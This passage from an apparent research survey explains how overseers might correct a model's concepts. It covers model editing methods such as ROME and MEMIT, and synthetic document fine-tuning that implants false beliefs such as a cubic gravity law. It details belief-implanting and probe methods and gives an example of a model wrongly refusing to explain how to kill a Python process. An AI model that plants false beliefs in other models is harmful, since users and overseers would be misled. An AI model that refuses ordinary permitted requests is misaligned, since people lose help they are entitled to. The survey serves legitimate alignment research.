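An overseer who wanted to correct a model this way would first need a case that the model gets right for the right reason. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process may still explain how to stop one. But that case is a poor anchor if the model sorts requests by their verbs. It would then be answering only because "stop" sounds harmless, which wouldn't help it learn why "kill" is harmless here too. The overseer could check by asking how to stop someone's breathing. If the model helps with that too, its anchor is brittle, like that of the students who relied on the symmetry of the two carts.

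The overseer would also have to check that the learner accepted each step. *Overcoming Misconceptions with a Computer-Based Tutor* (Schultz, Murray and colleagues, 1987) describes a program that made this check for the table problem, using a fly on a road as its target. The program first confirmed that the student had the anchor right, that a hand pushes up on a stack of books. It then repeatedly looked for a case between the hardest one the student had got right and the easiest one the student had got wrong. After each answer, it asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, then asked the student to compare pairs of cases and change either answer if they wished.

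Fifteen university students who got the target wrong and the anchor right completed the sequence. At the start, nine rated their confidence in the wrong answer at 4 or 5. At the end, 14 gave the right answer with a confidence of at least 4. The remaining student understood the analogies but refused to believe the conclusion. The program asked for comparisons even when answers were right, which makes it less likely that the others changed their answers merely because it kept asking. A more serious concern is that most students needed a hint at some point. An experimenter also sat with them to keep them thinking aloud, and there was no comparison group.

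The same search for the gap would be easy to run on a model, but the model's agreement would be weaker evidence than a student's, since it may not carry over to the next conversation. If the overseer trains the model on text that moves from an anchor to a target in small steps, the overseer should therefore test it in fresh conversations and include cases that the text never mentioned. Kapon and diSessa similarly asked their students about floors, walls and a weight hanging from a rope. Sara said that a wall pushes back because "it has the same springiness as the table", which is much better evidence than a correct answer about the table alone. If a model got the intermediate case right and the next one wrong, the overseer would know that another bridge is needed between them.

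## Experiments that edit concepts directly in a model's weights

A tutor can change a student's ideas only through what the student sees, hears and says, but an overseer can also change a model's weights directly. Model editing makes a small, targeted change to the weights to alter one piece of knowledge, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Researchers developed it for single facts and later tried it on concepts.

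### How ROME changes a fact

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "location" and "Seattle". An edit changes the object the model gives for that subject and relation, for example from Seattle to Paris.

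Meng and colleagues first had to find where a model retrieves such a fact. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They used a procedure they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicted "Seattle", and they saved all its activations. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the restoration run, they kept the noise but restored the saved activation at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that activation must have carried information about the answer.

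Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. ROME therefore edits one of these layers.

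A feed-forward part contains two weight matrices, and ROME changes the second, W. The researchers treat W as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key is a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and the value is a list of numbers that represents what the model recalls about it. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*. The researchers run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and average the activations that enter W at the last token of the name.
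2. Find a new value, v\*. They search for the output that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model keeps treating it as the same kind of thing.
3. Change W so that the key k\* produces the value v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

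$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix and W the original one. The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the model produces before the edit. The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. The researchers estimate C from Wikipedia, and it captures which directions other keys commonly use. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, so it has rank one.

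The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key k:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle itself. For a key where it is 0.1, the output moves a tenth as much, and where it is 0, the output doesn't move. This protects unrelated facts, but the edit also has little effect when the model processes a name or phrase with a very different key.

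Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After each edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one for all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the right answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well on paraphrases (87.9%) but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

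Some edits also affected sentences about other topics. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, though it still gave physics as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. The vaccine claim is false, and the researchers warn that edited models make up plausible details. They did not investigate other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or spatial knowledge.

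Later editors, such as MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once, build on the same idea. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET all make assumptions about how models store facts in their weights. If models store concepts differently, all four could fail for the same reason.

### Swapping the definitions of 452 concepts

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built an early test of whether these methods work on concepts. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, contains 452 concepts and 8,767 instances, such as the concept "publisher" and its instance Victoria University Press. The researchers replaced each concept's definition with that of another concept, sometimes from the same broad class and sometimes from a different one. For example, a publisher might become "a very tall building",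 which is the definition of a skyscraper.

They measured whether the definition had changed with a score called Reliability, which is the model's accuracy at predicting the new definition after the words "The definition of publisher is". To find out whether the category had changed too, they asked the model before and after the edit whether each instance belonged to it. They call the result Instance Change, and it is the average over instances of

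$$I_{\theta}(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)$$

where t is the instance, C is the original concept and C\* the redefined one. I equals 1 if the model places the instance in the concept and 0 if it doesn't, with θ standing for the original weights and θₑ for the edited ones. Victoria University Press therefore scores 1 if the model called it a publisher before the edit and no longer does. The researchers had already removed instances that the model didn't recognise.

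The table gives the results, in percent, for the Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights and swaps within the same broad class.

| Method | Reliability | Accuracy on reworded prompts | Unrelated definitions left unchanged | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 0.66 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 32.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 | 30.8 |
| Prompt only | 89.2 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 3.8 |

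After fine-tuning, the model scored perfectly on the new definition but still classified more than 99% of the instances as before. The new definition also appeared when the model wrote freely. GPT-4 judged 366 of its definitions closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one. Such a model could write that a publisher is a very tall building and still classify Victoria University Press as a publisher.

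ROME did much better, but about two thirds of the instances still didn't change. Its advantage also depended on the model. On Mistral-7B, ROME's Instance Change was only 10.6, and on the older GPT-J, fine-tuning scored 19.3 to ROME's 14.2. No method scored above 36 on any of the four models. All four are much weaker than current models, and this kind of fine-tuning targeted only the definition, so the results don't show what richer training text would do.

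The way ROME works suggests why so many instances kept their old category. When someone asks whether Victoria University Press is a publisher, the model processes both names. The edit changes what the model retrieves at "publisher", but the researchers chose the new value to produce a definition, not to classify companies. The press has its own key, which the model can still use to retrieve the fact that it publishes books. ROME's standard search also penalises changes to how the model completes "publisher is a". This penalty helps when editing a fact about a building in Seattle, which should remain a building, but it works against an edit meant to change a category.

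Another possible explanation is that ROME doesn't change attention, so it may miss part of what links instances to their concept. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ran causal tracing on "publisher". When the prompt named only an instance, the feed-forward parts mattered most at an early stage, as in Meng and colleagues' work. When the prompt named both an instance and the concept, attention in the earlier layers became more important. This evidence is suggestive and comes from a few worked cases, and the researchers call their own account of the mechanism cursory.

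### Potemkin understanding

The fine-tuned Llama-2 is an artificial example of a fault that Mancoridis and colleagues found in unedited models. These models nearly always defined concepts correctly but often misapplied them. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, the model correctly said it didn't.

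They define the fault precisely. Let f(x) be the model's verdict on whether x is a valid use of a concept, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but} \quad f \neq f^*$$

Exams designed for people can miss this fault, because a model may make a mistake that no person would.

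A single definition may be too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on ten further examples. In another experiment, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. Their grades were wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers consider this a lower bound on the problem because cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer aren't counted.

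Reliability in ConceptEdit is a keystone test with one question, which asks the model to define the edited concept. An overseer who edited a model's concept of harm could get a perfect definition from a model that still refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Current models probably have fewer mismatches between definition and use than those of 2024 and early 2025, but a definition is still not a safe test of an edit, because the edit itself can create a mismatch. Llama-2 matched the tested instances to their concepts before the edits, and fine-tuning created the mismatch. The overseer needs to ask the edited model to classify new cases, produce examples and change a non-example into an example.

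### Many edits in a row

An overseer would probably want to change more than one concept. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, used ROME to make a series of edits to Llama-2 and found that concept edits did damage sooner than fact edits. When they edited facts, the model's other abilities were fairly stable for about 50 edits and declined noticeably after 100. When they edited definitions from ConceptEdit, accuracy on the edits themselves fell to 28% after 100 edits and 10% after 200. By then the model scored zero on mathematical reasoning, question answering and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Instance Change dropped from 25 after 20 edits to 10 after 100.

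Ma and colleagues trace the damage to a quantity called the condition number,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where σ_max and σ_min are the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a list of numbers. Each ROME edit adds something to the same matrix. As the edits accumulate, σ_max grows while σ_min hardly changes, and a matrix with a high κ is easier to disturb. Each new edit can then do more harm to existing associations than the one before. The researchers' remedy, PRUNE, shrinks the largest stretches in the sum of all the edits. With PRUNE, accuracy after 200 concept edits was 36%, and most of the model's reasoning ability survived. Instance Change still never rose above 32.

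More recent editors can handle far longer sequences of edits. MOSE, introduced by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding to it. Like a rotation, this leaves κ unchanged. After 4,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE scored 99% on facts and 79% on concept definitions. AlphaEdit scored 90% and 70%, while ROME and MEMIT scored zero on both. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, every editor that still worked also scored lower on concepts than on facts.

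The gap may partly reflect the test, since ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts and the 4,000 edits presumably change many of them more than once. A more serious limitation is that the main comparison scores the new definition, rewordings of it and unrelated prompts, but not Instance Change. Better arithmetic clearly preserves more definitions, but a model that scores 79% could still classify most instances as it did before.

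### Edits to moral judgements

Moral judgements are closer to the concept of harm than publishers and skyscrapers are. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) used GPT-4 to generate about 1,200 edits that replace an ordinary judgement with an unusual one, and tried them on GPT-2 XL. One edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They then reworded either the linking verb ("cheating showcases") or the action ("bending the rules during an exam"). The table shows how often the new judgement was the model's top answer.

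| Method | Edited wording | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 18% | 16% |
| ROME | 100% | 79% | 27% |
| LoRA | 100% | 93% | 86% |

ROME's drop to 27% is expected from its formula. Ripa and Davies used the action as the subject, so the key came from the words describing the action, and a different description produces a different key. The edited model therefore labeled cheating on an exam as creative mainly when the prompt described it in those words.

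LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. It did much better than ROME on reworded actions, so ROME's failure doesn't mean that GPT-2 XL can't recognise two descriptions of the same act. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral judgements may be spread more widely across the weights than facts are, though they didn't test this directly.

Some of the rewordings were hard for reasons that have little to do with concepts. One, "committing academic dishonesty", contains the old judgement. The test also covers only changes in wording. Ripa and Davies edited and scored broad actions, such as telling the truth, separately from specific ones, such as being transparent in business dealings. Their results therefore don't show whether changing the model's judgement of the broad action would also change its judgement of the specific one, which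 an overseer would need to know to revise a concept.

### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually means others should change too. Ma and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with introducing the term "ripple effects" for these consequences. If a country has a new president, for example, the answer to "Who is the president's spouse?" should normally change. An edit that alters only the president's name leaves the model with two inconsistent answers.

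Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generated tests of this kind automatically. One program searched a database for rules that tend to hold, such as "married people have the same citizenship", and a language model turned the rules into questions. After an edit that makes Valerie Hobson Australian instead of British, a related question would be what nationality her husband is. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the expected answer. On one dataset, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.45 on the related questions. GPT-2 Medium, edited with ROME, scored 16.4 and 8.7.

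These figures are weak evidence about ripple effects because the edits barely worked. Some of the sample questions also ask for facts that don't seem to depend on any edit, such as Carl Sagan's occupation. A low score on such a question could mean that editing had damaged what the model already knew. A third editor, Knowledge Neurons, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the related questions. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation. But Meng and colleagues had found that Knowledge Neurons rarely made effective edits, so the model may have been answering from knowledge the edits hadn't changed.

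### No agreed standard for a correct revision

The rule about citizenship is also weak because many married people have different nationalities. If Hobson became Australian, it is unclear whether her husband would too. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that questions like this often have no agreed answer. Editing a model's belief is a form of belief revision. Philosophers have studied how a rational person should revise beliefs in response to new information for decades, but they haven't settled on one theory.

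Suppose someone edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, and nobody can say exactly what probability the edited model should give to each. Editing the model to believe that the moon is made of cheese would have more implications for the history of the solar system than we could list. Even ordinary information can have consequences that are hard to judge. If biologists find that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

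The right response also depends on what the model already believes and on where the new claim comes from. Most edits give the model only a sentence, without a source or any surrounding conversation. Hase and colleagues also question whether a model always has a single belief to edit. A model trained on many authors' writing may imitate different authors in different contexts, and an edit might change what it says in only some of those contexts. A few more training steps on one sentence also may not lead the model to the conclusions a rational person would draw from it, because predicting text doesn't teach a model how to revise its beliefs.

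One study proposes testing edits in a small artificial world where the right answer is known. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on generated sentences with fixed statistical links between properties. For instance, someone who attended a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the exact probability each related claim should have after an edit. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these targets, so edits can fail to spread properly even when researchers know exactly what the probabilities should be.

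The objection also applies to Instance Change. If a swap gave "publisher" the definition of a record label, some companies would fit both definitions and should stay in the category. A perfect score would then be below 100, and nobody has calculated what it should be. But this overlap can't explain fine-tuning's low score, because fine-tuning scored 0.44 when the new definition came from a different broad class and nearly every instance should have left the category.

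The missing standard matters less when an overseer is correcting a real mistake, because the correct consequences are the true ones. If a model has learned that whales are fish, a biologist can list what should follow from the correction. But almost all tests of editing insert falsehoods into models that were right, and Hase and colleagues report earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistaken beliefs. They add that, as models become more knowledgeable, the remaining errors are on questions so difficult that even collecting correct answers is hard.

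### Comparison with category mistakes in people

ConceptEdit's results appear to confirm Chi's claim that correcting single beliefs doesn't fix a category mistake. Students can learn many correct facts about blood circulation and still fit them into a false model of it. Similarly, Llama-2 acquired a new definition but still sorted most instances as before.

However, the edits gave Llama-2 a false definition of a concept it had already learned fairly well. A student who memorised for a test that a publisher is a very tall building, but went on calling Victoria University Press a publisher, would be declining to apply a nonsensical sentence, not making a category mistake. The old classification survived in both ConceptEdit and Chi's examples, but it was wrong only in Chi's examples. ConceptEdit also didn't test the remedy Chi recommends. She expects a change of category to require teaching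 about the new category, and the benchmark supplied only one line of text with no explanation.

diSessa's account of knowledge in pieces fits the moral edits somewhat better. It predicts that a correction will work in situations that resemble the lesson and that the old answer will return in others, and ROME's edits followed this pattern when the description of the action changed. But LoRA reached most of the reworded actions in the same model. How far a correction spread depended heavily on how the researchers made it, so ROME's narrow edits can't show that the model's own concept was in pieces.

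A fair test of Chi's claim would start from a category mistake that a model actually makes and compare editing separate beliefs with editing the category. ConceptEdit can't make this comparison because it edits only definitions.

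## Experiments that fine-tune a model on documents about a changed world

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers describe a world in which a chosen claim is true, have a language model write thousands of documents as if they came from that world, and fine-tune another model on them. This gives the model much more material than editing its weights, where researchers usually supply one new sentence. Someone who learned that cakes bake at 450°F would expect recipes, ovens and kitchen safety rules to be different too, but a one-sentence edit leaves the model to infer those changes.

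Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false claims. They measured belief depth to find out whether the model believed the claims or only repeated them. They checked whether it used a claim in other tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for ordinary knowledge.

### From a description to a trained model

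The researchers begin with several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true. In the cake example, professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F instead of the usual 350°F and use frozen butter. The description includes reasons, background and consequences, which settles some of the questions that editing the claim alone leaves open. For instance, if gravity followed a different law, the length of the year might change or something might keep it the same, and the researchers can specify which.

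To turn the description into documents, a language model lists suitable types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates specific ideas for each type, writes the documents, and then criticises and revises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar pipeline with 11 key facts, 75 types of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in total. Each idea yields between one and ten documents. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens, at a cost of roughly $80.

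Before training, they put a short tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Training then raises the probability of each next token as usual, but skips the tag:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here k is the number of tokens in the tag, which is zero for a web page. The model sees the tag before every synthetic document, so it can learn to associate the topic with the tag, which makes it less likely to bring the topic up elsewhere. Models trained without the tag and the web pages mentioned the implanted claims much more often in largely unrelated conversations.

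### The 24 claims

In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B for each claim. They sorted the claims by how hard they expected each one would be to implant. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing contradicts the claim |
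| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | News reports contradict it |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge contradicts it |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance; cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge contradicts it |

They compared document fine-tuning with prompting and model editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the one that worked best. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that restricts its changes to directions that should not disturb a large set of reference facts. AlphaEdit changes one association at a time, so they split each description into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit, such as changing the temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F.

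### Using a claim in other tasks

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should act on that belief even when nobody mentions baking temperatures. In one test, the researchers asked for practical work, such as code for a smart oven. In another, they asked about a consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

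Prompting and document fine-tuning both did well on these tests, though less well with egregious claims. Fine-tuning's result is more impressive because the training documents looked nothing like the tasks. The model trained on the gravity claim even gave a different estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Fine-tuned models also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that fitted the false claims, although all the synthetic documents were in English.

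AlphaEdit largely failed, often implanting one detail or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Slocum and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the method identifies a subject. Like ROME, AlphaEdit relies on the activation at the last token of the subject's name, but that activation also reflects everything earlier in the sentence. For example, "the amendment" is too vague to identify the Kansas vote, but a phrase long enough to identify it produces a noisy activation. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

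This comparison uses AlphaEdit for a task it wasn't designed for. AlphaEdit can change a single fact, such as a country's capital from Paris to Rome, but the claims tested here were whole stories. Its failure is therefore better evidence about revising a connected set of ideas, which an overseer would need to do to revise a concept, than about correcting isolated facts.

### Defending a claim under challenge

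Prompting seemed to work as well as fine-tuning until the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. The fine-tuned models mostly kept the false claims, while the prompted models gave them up much more often. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise finds that, when challenged, models are less likely to keep facts supplied by a tag in the prompt than facts from document fine-tuning.

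The researchers also had Claude argue against each claim for four turns. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against it, but the fine-tuned model maintained that it had passed by 52% to 48% and answered Claude's objections by citing high turnout in rural counties. By the end, the prompted model called its own account "problematic".

Slocum and colleagues found that more reasoning hardly changed a model's belief in the false claims. They implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before it answers, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one answer it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Models switched between the false claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught these models to question their own beliefs,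 in which case newer models could do better.

Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full description of the real world. But search results describing the false world raised the original model's belief in those claims by about as much. The fall therefore shows how much these models trusted search results, and is little evidence that they held the implanted claims weakly.

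*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the doubt that models fine-tuned on such documents may only be playing a role, and adds that checking their beliefs is essentially as hard as checking any other model's. Slocum and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with one that they had told to pretend a claim was true. The pretending model answered simple questions convincingly but did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then tested the models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the claim far more often than the fine-tuned model did. This makes ordinary pretence an unlikely explanation for the fine-tuned models' answers on those two kinds of claim.

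### Why the gravity model rejected its own law

Newton's law gives the force between two masses as

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The false version divides by r³. Doubling the distance would then reduce the force to an eighth of its original strength, when it should fall to a quarter.

After fine-tuning, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false. Fine-tuning also worked poorly for the egregious claims as a group when the researchers gave the model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely.

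A likely explanation is that fine-tuning added the new law without removing the old one, and the type of question determined which law the model used. Solving a physics problem requires a formula, and fine-tuning had made the cubic formula the most probable one. The rest of the answer followed from that formula, and models seldom reversed a position they had taken early in their reasoning. To find an error in a text, the model had to compare the text with everything else it had learned in training, which included a great deal of support for the inverse-square law, from planetary orbits to many worked examples in textbooks.

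The Kansas model supports this explanation. When the researchers asked it for the error in its own account, it pointed to a detail about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. Asking for criticism was therefore not enough to expose an implanted claim. The model also needed other knowledge that contradicted the claim strongly enough. However, Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The framing of the request also made some difference, as models were sometimes better at finding the error when told that a different model had written the text.

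An overseer who tested the gravity model only on physics problems would have concluded that it fully believed the false law. An overseer could misjudge a correction in the same way, because a model might apply a new concept of harm when answering users' requests but return to the old one when reviewing another model's answers.

### Reading belief from a model's activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. It computes

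$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^{T}a + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where a is the list of activations when the model reads the last token of the statement, and training the probe sets the weights w and the number b. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements that sorted things into categories such as companies, artists and plants. They then gave it pairs of statements about each implanted claim, one true and one false. They counted a success for the implanted claim only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true statement false.

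The probe made this double mistake for most claims outside the egregious class, whether the model had been fine-tuned or prompted. But the prompted models had abandoned their claims under pressure, so a claim can register as true on this kind of probe without being a stable belief.

The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in it, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If any single direction in the activations marks implanted falsehoods as false, this probe has a good chance of finding it. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every false event set after the model's training cutoff and three of the five set before it.

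The model may still have believed the claims that the probe flagged, because the probe could have been detecting side effects of the training. The researchers found that it partly distinguished the normal from the surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, perhaps because their writer kept presenting the claims as unexpected discoveries. Including implanted true facts controlled for some of these side effects, but evidently not all.

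### Which features of the documents mattered

Slocum and colleagues also started with a set of poor documents, which had contradictions, vague references to the claim and unfilled placeholders for names, and had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. The fine-tuned model's belief in the claim rose substantially when the documents agreed with the description of the false world and when they stated the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

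The credibility of the people in the documents also had little effect, since belief was about the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. People, by contrast, often reject evidence because they doubt its quality, as they did in the experiments on anomalies.

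The researchers even put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The original model could easily recognise such documents as false when asked. Training on them still made the model believe the claims, and the warning weakened belief only in egregious ones. Unlike refutation texts, these documents followed the warning with a long argument for the claim and never explained the truth. Training on conversations in which a prompt instructed the model to pretend that the claim was true did prevent belief. Once the researchers removed the prompt, the model gave true answers again. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers.

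Varying the documents mattered most for applying a claim in new situations. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to produce them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. Fine-tuning in ConceptEdit had a similar weakness, and this result suggests that showing the new idea used in many kinds of text would partly fix it.

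The training text need not be documents. Made-up conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well, if the model trained on both sides. *From Style to Facts* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 models generalised new knowledge much better from questions and answers than from article-style text. The two results don't conflict, but they leave open how much of the benefit comes from the documents themselves and how much from repeating a claim in varied settings.

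### Plausibility

Plausible claims were easier to implant on almost every test. Implanting most claims took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For egregious claims, more documents continued to strengthen belief, and the documents also needed to be more varied. One such claim was that programmers commonly mark code with "ignore below" and that reviewers then skip it. When the researchers trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones, for the same number of steps, belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible claims did not fall.

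The researchers also tried to predict how well fine-tuning would work. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief across the 24 claims after fine-tuning. Asking the model to rate how plausible a claim seemed was a worse predictor.

One would expect these results if Posner's plausibility condition, that a new idea must fit with the learner's other knowledge, also held for models. The gravity model is an especially good example because it could apply its new law but did not defend it.

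But the four classes of claim differ in how much the model had already read about their subjects, as well as in how well they fit. It had read nothing about events after its cutoff and a vast amount about gravity. Egregious claims might be hard to implant just because 40,000 documents are few compared with the pre-training text that supports the truth, and not because ideas conflict. To separate the two explanations, researchers could choose two facts that appear equally often in pre-training, one connected to many other facts and one isolated, and try to replace each. Posner's condition predicts that the connected fact would be harder to replace.

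A believable explanation might also make a claim more plausible, as plate tectonics did for moving continents. Slocum and colleagues say they used detailed descriptions partly for this reason. In their experiments, documents worked better than plain informational text of the same total length. But both kinds of text supported the same claim, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

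The effect of plausibility may persist as models improve. In tests on models with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief in the implanted claims was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. The tested models are much less capable than today's best, which may be better at detecting contradictions while they reason.

### Whether related beliefs move too

A changed concept should change the beliefs that depend on it. One researcher tested this in two small Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion weights) by fine-tuning them on three sets of synthetic documents. Before and after training, probes gave each statement a probability of being true. For the cake claim, the average probability of the implanted statements rose by 0.53 in the smaller model and 0.38 in the larger one. The average for statements that should have become more likely as a result rose by 0.27 in the smaller model and fell by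 0.02 in the larger one.

The pattern varied with the claim. When the documents said that the results of arithmetic depend on where one is, scores for related statements rose by 0.10 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one, and scores for their negations fell by more than 0.2 in both. When the documents reported a new dwarf planet, scores for related statements barely changed. The smaller model's scores also changed for unrelated statements that should have stayed the same, so some of its apparent generalisation was probably just imprecision.

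These results seem less encouraging than those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that a much larger model used implanted claims in estimates only distantly related to them. The choice of statements may explain part of the difference. One was that school science curricula had been updated. A new dwarf planet makes that only slightly more likely, so a very small change could be correct. Hase and colleagues' objection to tests of editing also applies here, because nobody has worked out how much each related belief should change.

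The training also made true and false statements on unrelated subjects harder for the probe to tell apart. In the larger model, the average gap between their probabilities fell from 0.88 to about 0.73. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations didn't have this effect, but fine-tuning on mathematics problems reduced the gap almost as much, so the documents' false content may not be the only cause.

### From facts to attitudes and behaviour

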